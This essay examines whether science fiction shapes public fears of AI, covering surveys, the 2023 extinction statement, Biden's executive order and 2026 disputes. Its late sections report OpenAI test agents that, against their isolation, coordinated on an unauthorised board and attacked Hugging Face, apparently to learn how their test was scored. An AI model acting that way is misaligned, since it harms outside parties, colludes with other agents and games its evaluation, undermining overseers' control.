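People's views of AI may depend less on how much science fiction they watch than on how far they believe it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from the spring of 2020 of 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. When asked which images of AI they knew from entertainment, 527 picked killer robots and 647 picked helpful ones. When asked what AI can do, 228 (19%) said it could take over the world, and 624 said it could replace human jobs.

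People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could take jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news, by about the same amount. Nader and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for age, education or anything else.

They got stronger results when they compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who thought it didn't. By their published counts, 42% of the first group and 15% of the second, excluding people with no view, said they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. The first group were also more optimistic about the future of AI, and fewer of them thought it could replace jobs or spy on people.

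People who thought the films' portrayals of AI were realistic were slightly more likely to say that AI could take over the world (24%, against 19% of those who thought them unrealistic). Nader and colleagues give a p-value of .005, which would make a gap this large very unlikely to arise by chance. A standard test on their published counts gives about .19, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about one time in five even if the two groups didn't differ. Their figure may come from a test that also included people who answered "neither". The abstract also suggests that people who found the portrayals realistic were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots than lost jobs, but in the published counts more than twice as many of them chose lost jobs.

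Even a solid association would be hard to interpret, because how realistic a film seems depends on what the viewer thinks AI can do. Someone who already believes that a machine could love a person will find *Her* realistic, so the belief need not have come from the film.

The ratings of individual films are more surprising. 44% of respondents called the portrayal of AI in *2001* realistic, compared with 35% for *The Terminator*. 21% thought *2001* portrayed AI positively and 19% negatively, while most of the rest chose a mixture. HAL, the ship's computer, kills four people, so either many respondents barely remembered the film or they took his intelligence and good manners into account. Writers who blame HAL for the fear of computers are assuming that other viewers interpreted the film as they did.

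Nader and colleagues had also shown clips to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. One participant thought that AI might really destroy the world, but nothing like the way it happens in films. The participant expected a system that was very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another to ruin everything by accident while trying "to optimize some product", a scenario close to Bostrom's paperclip maker. It would be misleading to count this participant as someone frightened by films.

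Fiction can still shape how people argue about a machine. Nader and colleagues describe the reaction when New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. Many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people, and city council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots. The contract ended in April 2021. The comparison may have helped end it, but New Yorkers could also have disliked police robots without having seen the episode.

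### Hopeful newspapers and a worried public

People who blame fiction sometimes blame journalists as well. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had convened the Asilomar meeting in 2009, analysed three decades of *New York Times* articles about AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Interest rose markedly after 2009, and the coverage was generally more positive than negative, although it also included worries about control and ethics. According to Nader and colleagues, the newspaper linked AI with space weapons in 1986, science fiction in the 1990s, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016.

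Brewer and colleagues found a similar balance in 2020 when they read 114 stories from American newspapers and television news that appeared between their two surveys. Of these stories, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. Survey respondents, by contrast, mentioned a Pandora's box (13%) more often than progress (9%).

Following technology news predicted both Pandora's box answers and answers about progress in that survey, but science fiction viewing didn't predict Pandora's box answers. The gap between people's pessimism and the tone of newspaper coverage is therefore weak evidence that the pessimism came from films. Readers may also remember one alarming story and forget two cheerful ones, or may work out that they could lose their jobs to software that writes reports. The two sets of percentages don't compare neatly either, because one measures people's first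 thoughts about AI and the other measures the tone of news stories.

Press coverage of AI may also have become more negative. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI coverage had grown and its tone had worsened. Fast and Horvitz's finding covers the decades when most adults of 2020 formed their first impressions of AI, but not the years since.

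A survey in the United Kingdom contrasts most sharply with the optimistic *New York Times*. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described eight common stories about AI to respondents, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked how they felt about each. Only two, including one about AI making life easier, aroused more excitement than concern, so at least two of the hopeful stories must have worried people more than they excited them.

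That result casts some doubt on the hope, held by the sponsors of the Blue Sky scripts, that cheerful fiction would reduce fear of AI. But the researchers measured reactions to a story, not belief in it. Someone can be concerned by the idea of a robot uprising, or of an invasion from Mars, and still think it will never happen.

### Eight countries

Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence", and sorted the answers into groups. The table shows two of these groups, and how people who had heard of AI expected it to affect society in the long run.

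| Country | Worried answer | Excited answer | AI mostly good for society | AI mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% | 8% |

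Canadians were more than three times as likely as Indians to give a worried answer. Hollywood films alone don't easily explain this gap, since they are sold all over the world, but they could help explain it if Canadians have seen more of them or if Indians watch more films made at home. Kelley and colleagues point to the West's press and popular stories, and to South Koreans' everyday familiarity with robots and smart homes. They didn't test any of these explanations.

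The samples may also explain part of the contrast. The respondents belonged to online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria leave out much of the population and overrepresent city dwellers. Kelley and colleagues add that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers that please the interviewer.

Kelley and colleagues put mentions of Skynet, the Terminator and other fictional characters in a group they called "Futuristic", so a person who wrote only "Terminator" didn't count as worried. That was sensible, because some people mention the films more seriously than others. An Australian wrote about machines taking over humans, added a smiley, and then gave a serious answer about software that recognises faces. An American asked whether nobody watched films, because in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly", which treats fiction as evidence, the mistake Yudkowsky complained about.

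By 2019 people no longer needed fiction for examples of automation going wrong. A Brazilian cited the Boeing 737 Max, describing it as an aircraft that made its own decisions and caused two accidents with many victims.

### Asking people whether films influenced them

In *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 students of computer science and the humanities at the Central University of Jammu in India. Of these students, 67.5% (about 102) said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI.

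A student cannot know whether science fiction films influenced her opinion of AI, because she cannot compare it with the opinion she would hold if she had never seen one. She can only judge whether such influence sounds plausible, and it does, because people have been saying for decades that it happens. Her answer may therefore be better evidence of how widely people accept the claim than of whether it is true.

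How researchers recruit and question people can raise the figure further. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) drew 121 responses, first through online forums about science fiction and AI and then through the researchers' own contacts. Of the respondents, 113 (93%) said science fiction had influenced their views. The scale ran from 1 (not influenced) to 5 (extremely influenced), so four of the five possible answers counted as influence. Only 16 people chose the highest.

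Far fewer people mention science fiction when the question doesn't suggest it. Only 11% of the Americans in Brewer's survey thought of science fiction first, and few of the people who explained their views on autonomous weapons to Young and Carpenter mentioned it. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the drop from 93% to 11% doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. But it does suggest that many of those who agree that films influenced them wouldn't have said so unprompted.

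Asking whether science fiction influenced people's views of AI also doesn't show whether it made them more hopeful or more fearful. A student who hopes for a robot like R2-D2 and one who dreads a Terminator could both truthfully say they were influenced. The Jammu students were optimistic about AI in healthcare and automation but deeply concerned about misuse and loss of control, and 59% of Santos's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

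Eight of Santos's respondents said science fiction hadn't affected their views of AI at all, but their answers are no more reliable than those of the other 113, because they had no better way of knowing whether it had.

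## 2023 and 2024: Heads of AI companies sign warnings of extinction

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. IBM had spent the 1950s telling customers not to worry about computers, and in 2016 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, had dismissed the idea of a computer that escapes its operators as a movie plot.

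OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, so people no longer needed a film to picture a computer that could hold a conversation.

### A letter in March and a statement in May

Two warnings came out in spring 2023, and people often confuse them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, came first. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its reasons ranged from machine-made propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", so a person could sign it without fearing superintelligence.

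More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter by the time Reuters covered it. *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues) reports that Altman had not signed, according to the institute. Signing would have meant asking his own company to stop work. *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* (Gorrell) reports that the names of Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before publication, and that the institute removed both signatures as fakes. After the letter was public, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added.

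The second warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman and Gates, whose signatures had been forged in March.

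| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training the largest models for six months | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| Altman, Gates | No (forged signatures) | Yes |
| Hassabis, Amodei | No | Yes |
| Musk | Yes | No |
| Bengio, Russell | Yes | Yes |
| Yann LeCun of Meta | No | No |

The statement does not explain how AI might kill everyone, estimate how likely that is, or propose a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended its brevity to *Fortune*, saying that a longer text can bury the main message and that people might object to small details (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

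This let people with very different fears sign. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably sign, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average, roughly the confirmed death toll of Covid-19. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus could sign too. The list is good evidence that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they agreed about superintelligence or expected people to lose control of one.

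### "It's not alive"

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, answered a week later. In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the firm's website, he described AI as a computer program like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people". Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that AI has no goals and no wish to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

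He is probably right about the toaster, but a chess program isn't alive either, and it can still beat a person whether or not it really wants to win. People can also give software a goal without waiting for it to develop one by itself. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists were already using a program called AutoGPT, in which a user typed in a goal and GPT-4 broke it into steps and tried to carry them out. It usually got stuck because it wasn't capable enough.

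In his other phrase, "controlled by people", Andreessen assumes the point in dispute, since people can own a machine without controlling it. The institute had argued in March that nobody, including the makers of the new models, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, also stuck to his position. On the day of the statement, he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, in large part because it didn't exist yet. However, governments prepare for future pandemics even though the viruses that would cause them may not exist yet.

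He made a better argument to the BBC two weeks later, when he called the fear "preposterously ridiculous". He said that asking how to make such an AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable. Frank Whittle had actually applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but LeCun is right that it's hard to design safeguards for a machine whose workings nobody knows. However, engineers also learned by running jet engines until they broke, and as with Schmidt's self-driving cars, people can learn this way only if somebody survives the failure. LeCun still held his view in October 2024, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an AI threat to humanity was "complete B.S."

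### Were the warnings good for business?

Critics suspected a commercial motive behind both documents. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, told Narayan and colleagues that statements like the pause letter "are meant to raise hype". Meyer thought the May statement suited Altman and the other executives because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. A writer in The Wire Science asked why Dr Frankenstein was holding the pitchfork, and suggested that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they already do.

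Andreessen offered an economic version of the charge, using an analogy with Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. In his essay, which SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out. Andreessen had an interest of his own, since such regulation might hurt start-ups. According to TIME, his fund had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

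To gain protection from competitors, an executive needs a law, not just the attention that would serve as free advertising. OpenAI's record on laws is mixed. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. This fits Andreessen's theory, though Altman also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down smaller companies. But in 2022, when the European Union was drafting its AI law, OpenAI had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That fits Meyer's suspicion better, since a company can warn about future machines while resisting rules for the ones it sells.

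In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had signed the statement warning of extinction, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying. Hassabis, who had also signed the statement, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said.

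Hinton's reply is strong, but it doesn't show that the executives were sincere. He gave up a job at an AI company, and many other signatories, such as Russell or the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had no chatbot to sell. The best evidence about the executives is what they said before they had anything to gain. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which came out in a later lawsuit, makes it hard to believe that Altman invented the fear in 2023 to sell ChatGPT. A cynic could reply that Musk was rich and known to be afraid of AI, and that Altman was looking for money.

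The executives' motives don't settle whether the warning is true. Locksmiths profit from people's fear of burglars, but a householder can check the crime figures to see how common burglaries are. Self-interest is a good reason to give an executive's signature less weight, but not to ignore Russell's arguments, which were in print before OpenAI had a product.

### Biden watches Mission: Impossible

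President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published by the Associated Press the same day, describes how he came to issue it. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, recalled watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with the president at Camp David. The film's villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

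Within days, the press had turned this into a story about why Biden signed the order. Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire" him to sign it, and WFMK, a radio station in Michigan, called the order "partially inspired" by the film. The political scientist Daniel Drezner collected six more such headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, including one claiming that Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing the film. None of the six articles added anything about the order to the original report, so the eight accounts together are no better evidence than Reed's one remark.

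The Biden administration was working on AI policy before the film opened in the middle of July, so the film did not start that work. Senior officials had been meeting about it two or three times a week since the spring, as KTVZ, a television station in Oregon, reported in June. In May Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies. By 20 June the chief of staff's office was preparing a set of federal actions, according to PBS NewsHour's *Biden delivers remarks on artificial intelligence's risks and opportunities*. On 21 July, about ten days after the film opened, the administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was already developing an executive order.

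Reed didn't say which weekend he and Biden saw the film, as Popverse noted. If it was in August or September, the film could still have influenced the final text or made Biden more impatient to sign. But the text shows no sign of the film's influence. The order requires companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and covers privacy, civil rights, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content. The closest it comes to the Entity is in its definition of those models, which mentions the "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. Researchers had been writing about that possibility for years, so the White House could have known of it without the film.

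Reed himself said more about Biden's other experiences. Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Drezner guesses that the fakes had more effect on Biden and the film more effect on Reed. The two influences would be hard to separate, because the Entity also creates fakes. It tricks the submarine's crew with an enemy vessel that isn't there, and later imitates the voice of one of the hero's friends.

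After *WarGames*, Reagan asked his top general a question, and officials went to find the answer. Reed doesn't mention Biden asking or ordering anything after the Camp David screening. Drafts from before and after that weekend, with a relevant change between them, would be much better evidence of influence. Without them, the anecdote shows at most that a film gave a worried president another vivid example.

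### Altman and Her

Companies also used films to make AI attractive. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could talk aloud with almost no delay, laugh and sing. Altman posted one word that day, "her". Most readers took it as a reference to Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha. Altman had praised the film the previous September for predicting how people would want to use AI.

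Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, objected in a public statement a week later. She said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent two days before the launch to ask her to reconsider. When she heard the demonstration, she found one of the voices, called Sky, "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI stopped offering Sky and said the voice belonged to another actress using her natural voice. Altman said the company had cast that actress before he approached Johansson and had never meant the voice to resemble hers.

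The *Washington Post* then reviewed documents and recordings and reported that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. That supports the company's account of the casting, but the post still invited the comparison with Samantha, whether or not anyone had copied Johansson's voice.

*Her* is also an odd choice for an advertisement, because in it people build superintelligent machines and lose control of them. Samantha tells her lover that she is in love with 641 other people, and at the end she and the other operating systems, which have become far more intelligent than their owners, leave together for somewhere humans can't follow. They don't hurt anyone, but people can't stop them. Altman, presumably thinking of the first half of the film, was using it to promote a product almost a year after signing a warning about extinction.

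### What headlines about extinction change

The statement also renewed the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today, a position that *Big bang, low bar* reports and disputes. Hendrycks thought that people could address both present harm and the risk of extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks facing society.

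Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024, which they describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in how sensational it was.

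Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines about extinction and catastrophe changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
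|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The warnings had the effect their writers presumably wanted. The increase of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a step. But on a ten-point version of the same question in June, the increase was 0.31 and not significant after correction, so the effect is probably real but modest.

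Only one figure in the table, the fall of 0.42 in May, suggests a distraction. It narrowly missed significance after correction. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the headlines had any effect, about three of the 69 would look significant at the usual 5% level. The larger June study found a small increase. Judging from its published p-value, the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

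People in all the groups thought immediate harm more likely than existential harm, but they rated the two about equal in impact. This is strange if they took human extinction literally. Perhaps many of them gave high ratings to everything that sounded bad.

The experiments show that a minute or two of reading can change what people think AI is capable of, at least immediately afterward. Nobody questioned the participants again later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines after a year of similar ones.

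When Hoes announced the results online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, accepted the finding but objected to the phrase. The objection is fair, because the participants had read rewritten news, not science fiction, and the phrase makes the warnings sound as though they came from a film.

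The critics might also reply that Hoes and Gilardi tested the wrong kind of distraction. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and money that a foundation spends on superintelligence research can't also go to work on facial recognition. Researchers would have to compare agendas and budgets from before and after the warnings of 2023 to find out whether the warnings crowded out work on present harms.

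## 2025 and 2026: The dispute over whether the danger is science fiction

By 2026, people who wanted to dismiss a warning about AI often called it science fiction. Some of the loudest warnings now came from inside the companies that build the most capable models. In July 2026, the two sides had a real incident to argue about. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that work through a task over many steps with little supervision, and the agents broke into another company's systems.

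### Huang and the robots of *Star Wars*

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models. In an episode of the podcast No Priors about the surprises of 2025 and the outlook for 2026, he complained that "very well respected people" had painted a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* quotes him as adding that most of us grew up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful".

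His practical worry, according to PC Gamer, was that when 90% of the messaging is about doom, it scares people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. The 90% figure is his impression, and the American news stories that Brewer and colleagues read in 2020 presented AI as progress more often than as a danger. Fear has also led people to fund some safety research, as when Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

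Huang was more careful on the podcast than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. He acknowledged that the pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things". When a host asked whether they wanted regulations that would stop start-ups from competing, he said he didn't know. He also said that anyone who wanted to take AI to the level of a single, all-powerful "god AI" "should just stop everything". Many of the people he was criticising would agree with that, but they disagree with him about whether such a machine is coming, and its appearance in films doesn't settle that question.

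In an interview published on 23 July 2026, Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, 2026). He urged officials not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that hadn't materialised (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). That is a fair warning against writing detailed rules for imaginary machines, but officials can't prevent a disaster if they wait for it to happen before acting.

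In the same interview, Huang named R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars* as the closest thing to true AI that people can think of, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*. IBM had similarly compared Watson to the computer on *Star Trek*, but a friendly fictional machine is no better as evidence than a hostile one such as HAL.

Huang has a lot to lose if the warnings slow the industry down. Nvidia supplies OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Axios, had recently won approval to resume exports of some AI chips to China. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* raised the question of whether he was right or "just talking his book". Huang also questioned other people's motives, telling Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

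### What OpenAI's agents did

The break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code, had happened less than two weeks before that interview came out. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

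The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Some retellings confuse the companies' roles. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a joint project between the companies, but Hugging Face was the victim.

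On NPR's *Cineplexity*, a radio conversation about films, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel named HAL and the robot in *Ex Machina* as machines that turn out badly despite their makers' best intentions. He then described the Hugging Face agents as "sci-fi coming to life".

Unlike HAL, which kills to avoid disconnection, the agents apparently wanted to know how their work would be marked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, whereas HAL pleads for its life. They were more like Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person only because that helps it fetch the coffee. LeCun may be right that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, but the agents attacked a company without such a drive.

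HAL also seems to be conscious and says it is afraid. The motive METR describes doesn't require consciousness, so the attack doesn't show whether the agents are conscious. HAL's crew could judge what HAL was thinking only from what it chose to tell them, but investigators could read thousands of messages the agents left, which Brumfiel found "zany" and weird. They studied these messages only after the attack.

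The agents did far less harm than HAL, a single computer that kills four people aboard its ship. Nearly 60% of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, but according to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The closest parallel in the older films is *Colossus*, in which two defence computers start working together against their makers' wishes.

People could apparently have stopped the agents if they had known what was going on, and the published dates don't show the agents resisting a shutdown. In 2016 Eric Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous computer and start turning things off. HAL's crew became suspicious within a few scenes, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

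### The warnings of September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. RTHK (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but put the risk over the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI cleverer than people would obey its creators.

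Hubinger's estimate doesn't fully support Coxon's claim, because Coxon's deadline was about 2030 and Hubinger's was 2036. The warning also wasn't new, since the heads of both companies had signed the statement about extinction in 2023, but many more people heard it this time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post was viewed more than 110 million times within about a day, and described people's alarm at learning that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

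Amodei published his essay a few days later. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He compared studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

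Neither reason depends on a film. In 1965, I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and Hugging Face is a real company. The forecast of six to twelve months is much less certain, and Amodei presents it as a worry, not a calculation, but people can check it by September 2027.

He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

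Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were part of OpenAI's own test, not a public product.

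Governments were less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic, and he outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

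### One in ten or one in ten million

Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, responded on Bloomberg TV on 17 September to that month's warnings. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he called them a "wave of PR" and "much more science fiction than science". He agreed that AI poses real risks, including in cybersecurity, and wanted the industry to work on "practical engineering problems".

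Appearing in a film doesn't make an event less likely. A teenager hacks into a military computer in *WarGames*, yet Ng doesn't call hacking science fiction. To show that extinction is different, he needs to give a reason to think it improbable instead of just calling it fiction.

In December 2023, Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Spread evenly, that is one in 100 million per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is more than ten million times higher. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, ten times Ng's figure for AI. It is hard to see what evidence could justify Ng's confidence about a technology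 that changes every few months. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal judgment.

Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday even lower, at 0%, in an interview with CBS. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) adds that he considered such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He presumably meant that the chance was too small to bother with, since a literal zero would mean that no evidence could change his mind. LeCun, who had left Meta to start AMI Labs, expressed "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

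Ng gave a fuller answer at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved". He compared AI to aircraft, which nobody can control perfectly but engineers have made very safe by finding and fixing problems one by one.

The attack on Hugging Face fits his comparison well, because it was a failure that hurt nobody and that engineers could learn from. Amodei would use the extra time for much the same kind of work. The two disagree about how many harmless failures people will get before a disastrous one, and one harmless failure can't settle that.

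Ng also said that if somebody dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer. He was arguing that companies shouldn't escape responsibility by saying "my rogue AI did it", and he has a point, because OpenAI chose how to run the test. But the comparison is less helpful for predicting what an AI will do. A hammer does nothing unless someone uses it, whereas the agents, according to Amodei, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

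Constantin thinks Europe has already settled the argument, because the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control alongside the practical risks that Ng wants companies to address. The law shows that European legislators took the possibility seriously, but they could be mistaken.

### Who stands to gain

In New Delhi, Ng named three motives for the warnings: to gain publicity, to persuade investors that the technology is powerful, and to encourage governments to restrict the free models that compete with expensive ones. The investor Steve Eisman took a similar view. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes him as saying that AI companies were trying to "manufacture a crisis" and that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage".

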